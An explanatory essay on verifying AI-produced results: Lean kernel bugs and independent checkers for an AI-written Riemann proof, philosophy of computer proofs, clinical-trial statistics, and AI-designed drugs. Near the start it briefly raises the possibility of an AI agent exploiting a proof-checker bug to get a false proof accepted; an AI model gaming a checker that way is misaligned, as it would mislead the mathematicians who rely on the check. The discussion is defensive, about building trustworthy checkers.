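Lean's developers fixed the official kernel within an hour of learning about the bug. Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed. He compared independent checkers to a spare car that a driver tows everywhere, and that also won't start when the first car breaks down. Two days later de Moura had some evidence to the contrary, because an OpenAI system specialised in security had found several more mistakes in the official kernel and nanoda caught all of them. But people had gone looking for those mistakes, so the evidence does not show how nanoda would do against a false proof that someone believed.

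### A checker with its own proof

The Collatz bug matters more for AI-written proofs, because nobody can read 17 million lines to look for a trick. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026), who works on Lean, reports never having seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug unless someone had asked it to. But Breitner still thinks the real solution is a checker proven never to accept a false theorem.

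In his first attempt, which he began with Claude on 30 July, Breitner tried to use set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, to justify each step of each proof. This handled a large part of Mathlib but was too slow to be practical. Con-leche instead comes with a single proof about the checker itself, which covers everything it checks. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Con-leche checks Mathlib with 31% fewer computer instructions than the official kernel.

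The proof about the checker con-leche interprets Lean in set theory, treating every statement as a set and each proof of the statement as a member of that set. A false statement such as 0 = 1 corresponds to the empty set, so it cannot have a proof. The proof about con-leche shows that whenever the checker accepts a collection of definitions and theorems, they can all be interpreted this way. This rules out a programming mistake in con-leche like the one behind the Collatz disproof.

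This proof holds only if the set theory it uses is free of contradictions. The official Lean kernel checked it, so a bug in that kernel could in principle have let through a faulty proof about con-leche. The proof also doesn't cover the compiler, which turns con-leche's code into a program a computer can run, or the other software the program needs. To reduce the risk from bugs there, Breitner had AI translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and then prove that the translation follows the same checking method. A bug in Lean's compiler is unlikely to appear in Rust's as well, so it should not affect both versions.

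Claude also wrote con-leche and its proof, under Breitner's close supervision, so the same family of AI models produced both the Riemann proof and one of its checkers. That would be a serious weakness if con-leche were the only checker, but Claude did not write nanoda, another of the checkers.

Even if every kernel works perfectly, the logic they all follow could be flawed. Logicians have compared Lean's logic with set theory to see how much it assumes. Lean was already known to be free of contradictions exactly if the standard axioms of set theory, extended with infinitely many "strongly inaccessible cardinals", are too. These cardinals are infinite sets so large that the standard axioms cannot prove they exist. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) builds on this result to show that, for a broad class of statements about numbers and sets of numbers, Lean and the extended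 set theory prove exactly the same ones. The Riemann hypothesis can be put in that form.

Nobody can prove beyond doubt that this set theory is consistent, because Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. But a contradiction in it would undermine much more of mathematics than one AI-written proof.

### Errors in a human proof

The risks of machine checking look different when compared with those of human checking. The longest human proof, the classification of finite simple groups, lists all the building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a Lean version of 43.1 million lines, which dozens of AI agents had written in 24 days under the direction of its staff.

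Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) says that most of the errors the formalization exposed were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and conditions an author forgot to state. Thirty-four were more significant. The most serious was in the published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification. According to Cook's *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026), the theorem is true but that proof was wrong, so Cureton, Ilin and colleagues had to prove it another way in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

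For decades, expert readers had therefore missed a broken argument in one of the best-known proofs in mathematics, yet the classification survived. One plausible reason is that the mathematicians who proved it understood the subject well enough to be right about the theorem even when they got a step wrong. A proof that nobody understands lacks that protection, so people have to rely entirely on the check.

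The Lean version also has a weak point, because its final statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of all 26 exceptional groups in the list. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully, and he thought the best evidence that the statement is right was that Axiom had proved it. The proof is reasonable evidence against some mistakes, since a wrong definition that left a real group off the list would make the theorem false and impossible to prove. But a definition that was too broad would make the theorem easier to prove, and someone would have to read the definitions to be sure of finding that mistake.

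### Is it still a proof?

Philosophers discussed a similar question long before Lean. In 1976 Appel and Haken announced their proof of the four-colour theorem. They supposed that some map needed five colours, and showed that the smallest such map must contain at least one of a long list of arrangements of regions. For each arrangement, they used a computer to check that if a certain smaller map can be coloured with four colours, so can the original. Every smaller map can be coloured with four, so the original can be too, which contradicts the assumption that it needed five. The computer checks took more than a thousand hours.

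Tymoczko argued in 1979 that accepting the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem changed what mathematicians mean by "proof". People had always been able to check a proof for themselves, he argued, but now they had to trust a computer's report, which made the theorem depend on a kind of experiment. He imagined mathematicians on Mars who so admired a genius called Simon that they began to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. An appeal to a computer looks much the same to someone who cannot follow the calculation.

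The philosopher Paul Teller replied in 1980 that going through a proof is how people check it, not part of what makes it a proof. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version of the four-colour proof in the proof assistant Coq. This largely settled doubts about the original program, because Coq's kernel checked the whole argument, but it did not give mathematicians a reason for the theorem that they could grasp as a whole.

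De Toffoli and Duede revive the objection for Alpöge's proof in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that a proof is special because it lets people believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it. Mathematicians rely on each other for results outside their own field, but in principle each can check those results. De Toffoli and Duede also expect a proof to give mathematicians ideas they can use elsewhere, so on their view a derivation that nobody can understand does not serve the purpose of a proof.

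The best reply starts from an explanation that De Toffoli and Duede report themselves. Ordinary proofs are full of gaps and small mistakes, but on the standard account they still establish their theorems because someone could, in principle, turn them into complete formal proofs. If so, an actual formal proof must establish its theorem at least as well. Accepting a formal proof is also less like taking Simon's word than it seems, because people can check it themselves. Few people, if any, could check all 15,000 pages on finite simple groups, but anyone with about 50 gigabytes of memory can download the Riemann proof and run con-leche on it.

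The reply works for the question of whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. Hundreds of papers and books explore what follows if it is, and mathematicians can now rely on those consequences without understanding the proof. Hales, who wrote before the Riemann proof appeared, values mathematics most for its reliability in support of science and civilization, and machine checking makes it more reliable. "Empty triumph" is therefore too strong. But De Toffoli and Duede are right that mathematicians also wanted new ideas from the proof, and a kernel can't supply those. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich says in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* that Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35, which is correct but not interesting.

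### What Lean cannot check

Physicists and doctors can use Lean to check what follows from a model, but not whether the model is accurate. For example, Lean can confirm that "cold and rain" follows from "rain and cold", but someone has to look outside to find out whether it is raining.

This can still be valuable. Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site, reports that the physicist Joseph Tooby-Smith tried to put a 2006 paper about the Higgs boson into Lean and found a counterexample to one of its main claims. The paper gave a condition that was supposed to show exactly when a model with a second Higgs field is stable. People can use Lean to find an error like that, but not to learn whether nature has a second Higgs field or whether the imagined equations for quantum gravity describe the world. Physicists have no comparable program for answering those questions.

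For the cancer molecule, a simple model might assume that tumour cells multiply at a rate r, and that the drug kills them at a rate k times its concentration C in the blood. The tumour then shrinks whenever kC is greater than r. Lean could check the proof in an instant, and every kernel would accept it. But the model also assumes all the cells respond equally to the drug. If one cell in a million resists it, the tumour will shrink at first and then grow back, even though the proof is correct. Doctors can only find out whether such cells exist by studying real tumours and treating patients.

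## Testing a cure whose mechanism is unknown

Suppose doctors give the imagined cancer molecule to 100 patients, and 60 of them are alive two years later. The molecule may have saved some of them, or 60 might have lived anyway because the doctors picked patients fit enough to try something new. To learn what the molecule did, the doctors need to estimate what would have happened to these patients without it. The standard method is a randomised controlled trial, in which chance decides who receives the treatment and who joins a comparison group.

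### Why a trial needs no theory

In a hypothetical trial with ten patients, a computer picks five at random to receive the molecule. A year later those five are alive and the other five have died. If the molecule had no effect, the same five people would have survived whichever group they were in, and the computer picked exactly those five by luck. There are 252 ways to pick five people out of ten, so the chance of this was 1 in 252. This calculation depends only on the computer having picked at random, and not on any facts about cancer or chemistry.

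Randomisation stops the choice of patients from favouring the drug. If doctors chose who got a promising drug, they might pick their younger patients, and people who volunteered for it might take better care of themselves. Researchers can adjust for differences they know about, such as age, but randomisation also balances, on average, differences that nobody has measured or thought of. This especially helps with an unexplained drug, because nobody knows which differences between patients affect how well it works. The two groups in a single trial can still differ by luck, but the figure of 1 in 252 already allows for that.

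Blinding removes a bias that can enter after the groups are formed. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor the doctors who assess them know who is taking the drug, because the comparison group takes an identical-looking placebo. Without blinding, hopeful patients may report that they feel better, and a doctor who knows a patient took the drug may interpret an unclear scan as improvement. Blinding matters less if the outcome is death, which is hard to misjudge. It can fail when a drug has obvious side effects that reveal who is taking it.

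The researchers also have to say in advance which outcome will decide whether the drug worked, and when they will measure it. Otherwise they could measure twenty things and report the one that improved most. If a useless drug has a 5% chance of appearing to work on each of twenty independent measurements, it has a 64% chance of appearing to work on at least one. When a drug is unexplained, researchers have no theory to predict which measurement should improve, so they can easily mistake a chance improvement for a real effect.

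### How many patients a trial needs

Researchers usually design a trial so that it has a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a chosen size if it is real. The second figure is the trial's power. The number of patients needed in each group is then about

n = 16σ²/δ²

where σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much outcomes vary from patient to patient, and δ is the difference the drug makes to the average outcome.

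The 16 comes from a short calculation. The difference between the averages of two groups of n patients varies by chance, with a standard deviation of σ√(2/n). To pass the 5% test, the observed difference has to be at least 1.96 times that standard deviation. For an 80% chance of passing, the true effect δ has to be 2.8 times that standard deviation (1.96 + 0.84), so δ = 2.8 × σ√(2/n). Solving for n gives 15.7σ²/δ², and people round the 15.7 up to 16.

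For example, suppose the change in tumour width over three months has a standard deviation of 20 mm among similar patients. If a drug shrinks tumours by an extra 10 mm, its effect is half a standard deviation, and the trial needs about 64 patients in each group. If the extra shrinkage is only 2 mm, the trial needs about 1,600 in each group. If it is 40 mm, the formula gives four, although it is only approximate for groups that small. Doubling the effect cuts the number of patients needed to a quarter.

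The same formula works for outcomes that either happen or do not, such as death within a year. Then σ² is the average of p(1 − p) over the two groups, where p is the share of patients in each group who have the outcome.

### Rare and late harms

The calculation for harm is different. If n patients take the drug and none has a particular serious side effect, the risk may still be above zero. If the risk is p for each patient, the chance that all n avoid the side effect is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. This is the 95% upper bound on the risk, and statisticians call the result the rule of three.

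If a trial of 3,000 patients finds no cases of serious harm, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harm is about 1 in 1,000. If a health service then gave the drug to 100 million healthy people as a preventive, the trial would be consistent with serious harm to as many as 100,000 of them, or to none. To lower that limit to 100 people, researchers would have to give the drug to three million patients without seeing a single case.

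The rule of three does not depend on the drug's benefit, δ, so a stronger cure shortens the test of whether it works but not the test for rare harm. Four treated patients might be enough to reveal a dramatic benefit. But if none of them is harmed, the risk of serious harm could still be as high as 53%, by an exact calculation. A patient with months to live might reasonably accept that risk, but a healthy person would not.

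The rule of three is also optimistic, because it holds only if doctors would recognise a case of harm when they saw one. A drug might instead cause more of an illness that people already get. Suppose 1% of people in some age group have a heart attack each year, and the drug raises this to 1.1%. Among 3,000 treated patients, about 33 would have heart attacks instead of 30, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. By the sample-size formula, a trial would need about 166,000 patients in each group to detect it. Yet among 100 million people, the drug would cause 100,000 extra heart attacks a year.

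None of these figures covers harm that appears after the trial ends, which extra patients cannot reveal any sooner.

### Which stages AI could shorten

In 2026 Anthropic introduced a model that it said could help researchers design drugs ten times faster. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work* (2026) argues that the whole development process, which takes 10 to 15 years, will not speed up as much, because AI does little to shorten the work of showing that a medicine is safe and effective in patients.

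The early work on new drugs has already become faster. Insilico Medicine (2026), a company that designs drugs with AI, says it takes 12 to 18 months on average to choose a molecule for the final tests before human trials, compared with the usual 2.5 to 4 years. It makes and tests only 60 to 200 molecules per project. The later stages depend on other factors. The sizes and lengths of the three trial phases below are US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) figures, as given by AIAIAI.FYI.

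| Stage | Usual size and length | What could shorten it | What limits this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a molecule | 2.5 to 4 years | AI design | Experiments on cells and animals |
| Phase 1: safety and dose | 20 to 100 people, several months | Quicker permission to start | Time for side effects to appear |
| Phase 2: first signs of benefit | Up to several hundred patients, several months to 2 years | A larger effect, faster recruitment | Time for the disease to respond |
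| Phase 3: benefit and safety at scale | 300 to 3,000 patients, 1 to 4 years | A larger effect, faster recruitment | Time until the outcome that matters, and the numbers needed to find rare harm |
| Monitoring after approval | Years | More patients, for rare harm | Time, for late harm |

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is more optimistic about trials. He predicts that powerful AI could produce 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He blames bureaucracy for some of the delay in trials, but thinks much of it comes from having to evaluate drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has significant side effects, so researchers need huge studies to tell whether it is worth taking. Drugs that work very well get through faster. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for Covid in nine months, and Amodei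 thinks about two would have been enough. He expects each drug to take roughly a year, with many in development at once.

The sample-size formula supports much of this argument, because a trial of a drug with four times the effect needs a sixteenth as many patients. If the disease also kills within months, researchers see the outcome soon. A trial of the imagined molecule in patients with advanced cancer could plausibly show a benefit well within Amodei's year.

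His vaccine example is less straightforward. In the main trial of the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine, 8 vaccinated people and 162 people on placebo fell ill with Covid. Despite this very large effect, the trial needed more than 40,000 participants, because few people were likely to catch Covid in the few months it ran. About 22,000 of them received the vaccine, so by the rule of three, a harm that never appeared among them could still affect up to about 1 in 7,000 people. After millions of people had taken mRNA vaccines, health authorities discovered that they occasionally cause inflammation of the heart, mostly in young men. Approving the vaccines before anyone knew this was reasonable in a pandemic, when people would also have died because of a delay. Approving a preventive drug on similar evidence would be harder to justify if healthy people could safely wait for it.

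Ruxandra Teslo replied to Amodei in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, after he repeated the one-year estimate in an interview. Teslo separates the chance that a trial succeeds from the time it takes. Only about 10% of drugs that enter human trials succeed, and AI may well improve that. But researchers would still have to recruit patients, satisfy regulators and wait for the outcome.

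Teslo's main example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones. Researchers can test osteoporosis drugs unusually well in rats with their ovaries removed, and 83.7% of phase 3 trials of these drugs succeed, compared with an average of 57.8% across all diseases. But the trials usually enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion, because fractures are infrequent and researchers have to wait for enough of them. Only two candidate drugs remain in late-stage development.

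This shows that a high chance of success does not make a trial short. It is weaker evidence against Amodei, who was talking about drugs with large effects. Suppose 5% of untreated patients break a bone during a three-year trial. Testing a drug that reduced this to 3.5% would take about 2,900 patients in each group. Testing one that prevented every fracture would take about 150, or about 470 in a one-year trial. A far more effective drug would therefore make even an osteoporosis trial much smaller and quicker, provided it worked from the first day. If the drug took two years to strengthen bone, one year would be too short, however many people joined.

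Recruiting patients is a separate problem and can take years. Generate Biomedicines, which used AI to optimise an antibody for severe asthma, gave the first patient a dose in January 2026 and expects to finish enrolling in the first half of 2028, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Its two phase 3 trials need 786 people each. Teslo thinks AI can help a little by choosing trial sites, matching patients to trials and drafting documents, but expects larger gains from regulatory reform. In Australia, most early trials can start once an ethics committee approves them and the regulator is notified. Industry leaders told Teslo informally that this process is about twice as fast as the one in the United States.

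Researchers can also shorten a trial by measuring a surrogate endpoint, such as bone density, instead of the outcome that matters to patients, such as fractures. However, a drug may improve the surrogate without helping anyone. Establishing that a surrogate is reliable also takes time, and Teslo describes a 12-year effort to get bone density accepted for osteoporosis trials. The reward can still be large. A 2015 study that Teslo cites found that blood cancers attracted 112% more private research investment than solid tumours. The FDA accepted surrogates in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers, compared with about half for solid tumours. If AI makes drugs cheaper to design but trials stay slow, companies will probably concentrate even more on diseases whose outcomes can be measured quickly.

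For slow diseases, Amodei also hopes AI will produce better experiments on cells and animals, or even simulations, that predict what will happen in people. He thinks this will matter most for drugs against ageing. Better predictions might reduce the number of failed trials, but they are less likely to remove the need to wait and see whether harm appears late, because someone first has to show that the simulation predicts late harm correctly. Researchers could test it on drugs that people have taken for decades, but success with those would be weak evidence that it is right about a molecule whose mechanism is unknown. The Petrie-Flom Center piece argues that regulators should check such models against what happened to real patients, not only against other models.

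Amodei's estimate of a year is therefore reasonable for showing that a dramatic cure works against a fast-moving disease, but too short for showing that the same drug is safe for a hundred million healthy people.

### Rentosertib

The AI-designed drugs now in trials are much less dramatic than the imagined molecule. Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease of unknown cause that scars the lungs. Patients typically live two to four years after diagnosis, and existing drugs slow the disease without reversing it. Insilico used AI to design the drug and to choose the protein it blocks, an enzyme called TNIK.

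AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025) describes a randomised, double-blind trial with 71 patients in China. Seventeen received a placebo, and three groups of 18 received 30 mg of the drug once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day. Treatment lasted 12 weeks, and patients stayed on their usual medicines, as *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* notes. Forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath, rose by an average of 98.4 ml in the group taking 60 mg once a day (95% confidence interval for the change 10.9 to 185.9 ml). It fell by an average of 20.3 ml in the placebo group (−116.1 to 75.6 ml).

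This result is encouraging but far from conclusive. Combining the two intervals gives a difference of about 119 ml, with a 95% interval from just below zero to nearly 250 ml, so chance remains a possible explanation. The intervals imply a standard deviation of about 180 ml among patients. With that much variation, the sample-size formula gives roughly 40 patients per group to detect an effect of this size reliably, about twice as many as this trial had.

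Lung capacity was also not the main outcome of the trial, which researchers designed to test safety and tolerability. According to GEN, patients on the other two doses did not improve meaningfully. Insilico describes the result as dose-dependent, but patients who took 30 mg twice a day received the same daily total as those who took 60 mg once. Perhaps the drug has to reach a high peak concentration in the blood to work, or the 60 mg group improved by chance. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*, a review of research on the disease, reports that blood levels of several proteins linked to scarring also fell in the 60 mg group, but treats the drug's benefit as unconfirmed.

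Seven of the 18 patients on the highest dose had serious adverse events, compared with three of the 17 on placebo. That difference could easily be due to chance too. Liver toxicity and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment.

Insilico treated the first patient in its phase 3 trial in September 2026. The trial will compare rentosertib with a placebo in about 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres, for a year each. If the two groups are the same size and patients vary as much as in the earlier trial, it could detect a difference of about 60 ml, half the difference found earlier. It will be much less able to detect rare harm. Even if none of 160 treated patients had a particular side effect, the risk could still be nearly 2%, though that may be acceptable for people with such a deadly disease.

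The main results are expected in October 2029, according to the trial registry, three years after the first dose. Each patient takes the drug for only one of those years, so recruiting patients and running the trial take up most of the time. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) reports that Insilico took only about 18 months to go from choosing the target to choosing the molecule. AI may have saved the company one to three years at that stage, but phase 3 alone will take about three years.

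### Zasocitinib

Zasocitinib is much closer to approval. It is a daily pill for plaque psoriasis, a chronic disease that causes scaly patches on the skin. It blocks TYK2, an enzyme that helps carry the immune signals behind the disease. Nimbus Therapeutics discovered the drug, and Takeda now owns it. Dermatology Times' *Late-Breaking Data* (2026) reports two randomised, double-blind phase 3 trials of 693 and 1,108 people. After 16 weeks, 71.4% and 69.2% of patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin, compared with 10.7% and 12.6% on placebo and 32.1% and 29.7% on apremilast, an older pill.

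With a difference this large, the sample-size formula gives about eight patients in each group as enough to show that zasocitinib beats a placebo. A method better suited to small groups gives about a dozen. The trials needed their 1,801 participants mainly for other purposes, such as finding side effects. Serious adverse events occurred in 3.0% of patients on zasocitinib and fewer than 1% on placebo, but the trials revealed no new kind of safety problem. Reliably detecting a rise from 1% to 3% takes nearly 800 patients in each group, so testing for even a fairly common harm takes many times more patients than testing for benefit.

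*Once-Daily Pill Zasocitinib Clears Psoriasis at Toughest Sites* (Atta, 2026) reports that more than 90% of patients who responded to zasocitinib and stayed on it kept their improvement through week 60. But psoriasis can last for decades, so many patients would take the drug for far longer than anyone has studied it.

Takeda also compared zasocitinib directly with deucravacitinib, an approved drug that blocks the same enzyme, TYK2. The trial's principal investigator, Linda Stein Gold (2026), reports in *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data* that 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin at week 16, compared with 13.9% on deucravacitinib. Stein Gold attributes the difference to zasocitinib blocking TYK2 more selectively and suppressing one of the immune signals for longer.

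The FDA is reviewing Takeda's application for its psoriasis drug zasocitinib and is expected to decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). Takeda's head of research cites results from nearly 3,000 patients. Even if all of them had taken zasocitinib and none had suffered a particular harm, that harm could still affect up to about 1 in 1,000 patients, by the rule of three. Some took a placebo or another drug, so the actual upper limit is higher.

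Many people will probably call zasocitinib the first AI-discovered drug if the FDA approves it, but its makers disagree about how much credit AI deserves. Nimbus used physics-based simulation and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds. According to AIAIAI.FYI, Peter Tummino, Nimbus's research president, objects to calling a molecule from 2020 the "first AI-approved drug". IntuitionLabs traces the work back to physics-based modelling that Nimbus and the software company Schrödinger began around 2016. Graham Heap, a vice president at Takeda, gave AI more credit, telling Dermatology Times that it lets researchers design and screen far more compounds. Scientists chose the target themselves and knew why blocking it should help, and the software helped them find a molecule that fits it well.

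### Failures, and what the drugs act on

Several other AI-designed drugs have failed. IntuitionLabs reports that Exscientia's DSP-1181, which in January 2020 became the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials, was abandoned two years later. BenevolentAI's BEN-2293 missed its targets for effectiveness in 2023. Schrödinger halted work on SGR-2921 in August 2025 after treatment led to two deaths. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) describes how VRG50635, a candidate for the nerve disease ALS that Verge Genomics found using AI, never got beyond an early trial.

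Bilodeau also notes that AI drugs tend to do better than other drugs in phase 1. In phase 2, according to AJMC, they have generally failed about as often as others. One plausible explanation is that phase 1 mostly tests whether people can tolerate a molecule, and AI is good at designing molecules with suitable chemical properties. Phase 2 also tests whether acting on the chosen target helps patients, and a well-designed molecule can't make up for a badly chosen target. The sample is still small, and most of the drugs come from AI systems older than those of late 2026.

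All of these drugs act on proteins that biologists already knew. BioPharma Dive notes that deucravacitinib, which takes the same approach as zasocitinib, won approval for psoriasis in 2022, so doctors already had proof that the approach works. The asthma antibody from Generate Biomedicines blocks TSLP, as does an approved asthma drug.

Rentosertib is the most novel of them. Ren and colleagues cite earlier studies connecting its target, TNIK, to several of the signalling pathways that drive scarring, and other researchers had already made molecules that block it. One of the drug's lead investigators therefore went too far in saying that nobody had linked TNIK to fibrosis before, but treating it as a target in this disease was new. Insilico's software ranked TNIK first after the company had set it to look for novel targets within certain families of proteins. The researchers could then inspect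 the scores behind the ranking, and they tested the drug on human cells, mice and rats before giving it to people.

Researchers still do not know exactly how rentosertib would help a patient. In laboratory tests it blocked TNIK most strongly, but at somewhat higher concentrations it also blocked several other enzymes involved in scarring, so any benefit might come partly from blocking those. This uncertainty is ordinary for a new drug and much smaller than it would be for the imagined molecule.

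## What knowing a drug's mechanism adds

Doctors have relied for decades on drugs they understand less well than rentosertib, such as metformin for diabetes, lithium for bipolar disorder and surgical anaesthetics.

### Metformin, lithium and anaesthetics

Metformin lowers blood sugar in people with type 2 diabetes, and for years most researchers thought it did so mainly by stopping the liver from making glucose. An early theory was that it blocks complex I, a cluster of proteins that helps cells release energy from food. But metformin blocks complex I only at high concentrations, which normal doses produce in the intestines but not in the liver.

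Sebo, Chakrabarty and colleagues tested whether the drug works in the intestines instead (*Metformin inhibits mitochondrial complex I in intestinal epithelium to promote glycaemic control*, 2026). They bred mice whose gut lining makes a yeast enzyme that does part of complex I's job but that metformin cannot block. In ordinary mice, metformin made the gut take up more glucose from the blood and turn it into lactate. In the altered mice it did not, and their blood sugar fell much less. Their blood sugar still fell somewhat, so metformin may also act elsewhere in the body, or the yeast enzyme may be an imperfect substitute. All the mice were male, and nobody has done the equivalent experiment in people.

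Researchers know less about how lithium works. The psychiatrist John Cade reported in 1949 that it calmed about a dozen patients with mania. According to *At 75 Years, Is Lithium the Gold Standard in Bipolar Disorder?* (Belmaker, 2025), Cade tried it because of a completely false theory about uric acid. Around the same time, cardiologists recommended a lithium salt to heart patients in place of table salt, and many died of lithium poisoning. Mogens Schou later found that patients could take lithium safely if doctors measured its level in their blood and kept it within a certain range. He found the range by experience, without knowing what lithium did in the brain.

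For two decades, the leading theory was that lithium deprives overactive nerve cells of inositol, a molecule they use for signalling. But in 2020 Belmaker's laboratory reported that ebselen, another compound that lowers inositol in the brain, did not reproduce lithium's effects in important animal tests. Lithium also inhibits an enzyme called GSK-3, but only at concentrations at or above the top of the safe range. Belmaker observes that each generation of researchers has found lithium acting on whatever system they were studying. Another review, *Lithium in Bipolar Disorder*, attributes the benefit to several of these actions together. This explanation may be right, but it is hard to test because so many results would fit it.

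More than 300 million people a year have a general anaesthetic, according to *Windows to Consciousness*. Textbooks often say that the common anaesthetic propofol works through GABA receptors, proteins that quieten nerve cells. *Are “GABAergic” Agents Really So Selective for GABA?* (Kale, Goldstein and Pandit, 2026) reviewed 310 laboratory studies and found that most anaesthetics affect many proteins at similar concentrations. Propofol reaches half its maximum effect at 5.4 micromoles per litre on the most common GABA receptor, but at only 3.1 on one of the nicotinic receptors, which respond to a different signalling chemical.

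However, the protein that a drug affects most strongly may not be the one that matters. *Mapping the contribution of β3-containing GABAA receptors* describes mice with a single altered building block in one type of GABA receptor. Propofol no longer immobilises these mice, and it is less effective at making them unconscious. *Isoflurane Potentiation of GABAA Receptors Is Reduced but Not Eliminated* notes that the same change only partly protects mice from being immobilised by isoflurane, an anaesthetic gas. GABA receptors therefore matter a great deal for some anaesthetics, but nobody can fully explain how acting on them makes a person lose consciousness.

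Doctors can use these drugs safely because they have other ways to catch problems. An anaesthetic takes effect within minutes and wears off within hours, and an anaesthetist watches the patient throughout. Patients on lithium have regular blood tests, and millions of people have taken metformin over several decades. The imagined cancer molecule would have no such history, and close monitoring would not reveal late harm any sooner.

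Estimates of how many approved drugs lack a known target or a clear mechanism vary, partly because studies count different things. Researchers may know which protein a drug binds to without knowing why that helps the patient. *Identifying Mechanism-of-Action Targets for Drugs and Probes* reports that 7% of approved drugs have no known primary target and up to 18% lack a well-defined mechanism. *Network Analysis of Drug–target Interactions* found no known target for 61 of the 361 new drugs (17%) that the FDA approved between 2000 and 2015. *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* lists 49 of 583 FDA approvals (8%) from 2013 to 2023 as having an unclear mechanism.

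### What a mechanism adds to a trial

A trial measures a drug's average effect on the people who took part, at the doses they took. Doctors then have to treat people who are older, have other illnesses or take other medicines. Knowing the mechanism helps them judge which of these differences matter.

Clopidogrel, a drug that prevents blood clots, has no effect until a liver enzyme converts it into its active form. Some people inherit a faulty version of this enzyme, so doctors can predict that clopidogrel will protect them less, and can identify them with a genetic test. The heartburn drug omeprazole blocks the same enzyme, so the FDA advises patients not to take the two together. Researchers could not find all such problems by trial alone, because 1,000 drugs can be paired in 499,500 ways, too many to run a trial of each.

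Knowing a drug's mechanism can also suggest new uses for it. Imatinib was first used to treat a type of leukaemia, where it blocks an abnormal enzyme. It also blocks a related enzyme that drives a rare tumour of the stomach and bowel. Doctors therefore tried it against that tumour, and the FDA approved it for that use in 2002.

Metformin's mechanism may explain why its effect depends on how it is dosed. When Sebo and colleagues put metformin in the drinking water of obese mice for a month, the animals' blood sugar did not improve, although a single large dose by mouth did lower it. The team proposes that the gut lining absorbs metformin faster than it can pass it into the blood, so a large dose builds up there to the level needed to block complex I, while small sips do not.

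Knowing the mechanism also suggests where to look for harm. Blocking complex I makes cells produce lactate, and too much lactate in the blood can kill. Phenformin, a relative of metformin, blocks complex I at about a 45th of the concentration metformin needs, and regulators withdrew it because it caused dangerous lactate levels. Berberine, a food supplement, is about 1,300 times as potent as metformin at blocking complex I. Sebo and colleagues suspect that people tolerate it because a pump in the gut wall keeps nearly all of it out of the blood. If so, doctors have reason to worry about anyone who takes berberine with a medicine that blocks this pump, even if no trial has tested the combination.

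Doctors don't have this kind of help with lithium. Belmaker points out that no laboratory test can predict which patients will respond to it, and that chemists have no rational way to design a better version.

The philosopher Daniel Steel argues that when researchers use a drug's mechanism to predict what will happen in new patients, they need to compare only the steps where a difference is likely. He is responding to the worry that such predictions can seem circular, since checking that the mechanism works the same way in new patients means studying them, and doctors might then as well study the drug's effect directly. A doctor can already learn a good deal about clopidogrel's effect in a patient by testing the one liver enzyme, but nobody would know which step to test for the molecule.

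### Does a causal claim need a mechanism?

The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued in 2007 that to establish that one thing causes another in medicine, researchers normally need evidence both that the first makes a difference to how often the second occurs and that a mechanism links them. Statistics can mislead because of bias or chance, and knowing a mechanism doesn't rule out another process in the body that cancels its effect.

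A trial published in 2001 supports them. Leonard Leibovici took the records of 3,393 patients who had been in an Israeli hospital with bloodstream infections between 1990 and 1996. In 2000 he divided them at random into two groups, and someone said a short prayer for one group. The patients in that group had spent less time in hospital and had shorter fevers, and both differences were statistically significant. Almost all readers dismissed the result because they could not see how a prayer could change the past.

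The main objection is that doctors have sometimes been wrong to wait for a mechanism. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis had doctors at a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution after performing autopsies. About 11% of mothers at the clinic died in 1846, and about 1% in 1848. Many doctors still rejected his conclusion, partly because nobody could explain it until germ theory arrived decades later. Russo and Williamson use the case to show that doctors do ask for mechanisms. Critics such as Alex Broadbent reply that the doctors should have accepted the evidence they had, and that more mothers died because they did not.

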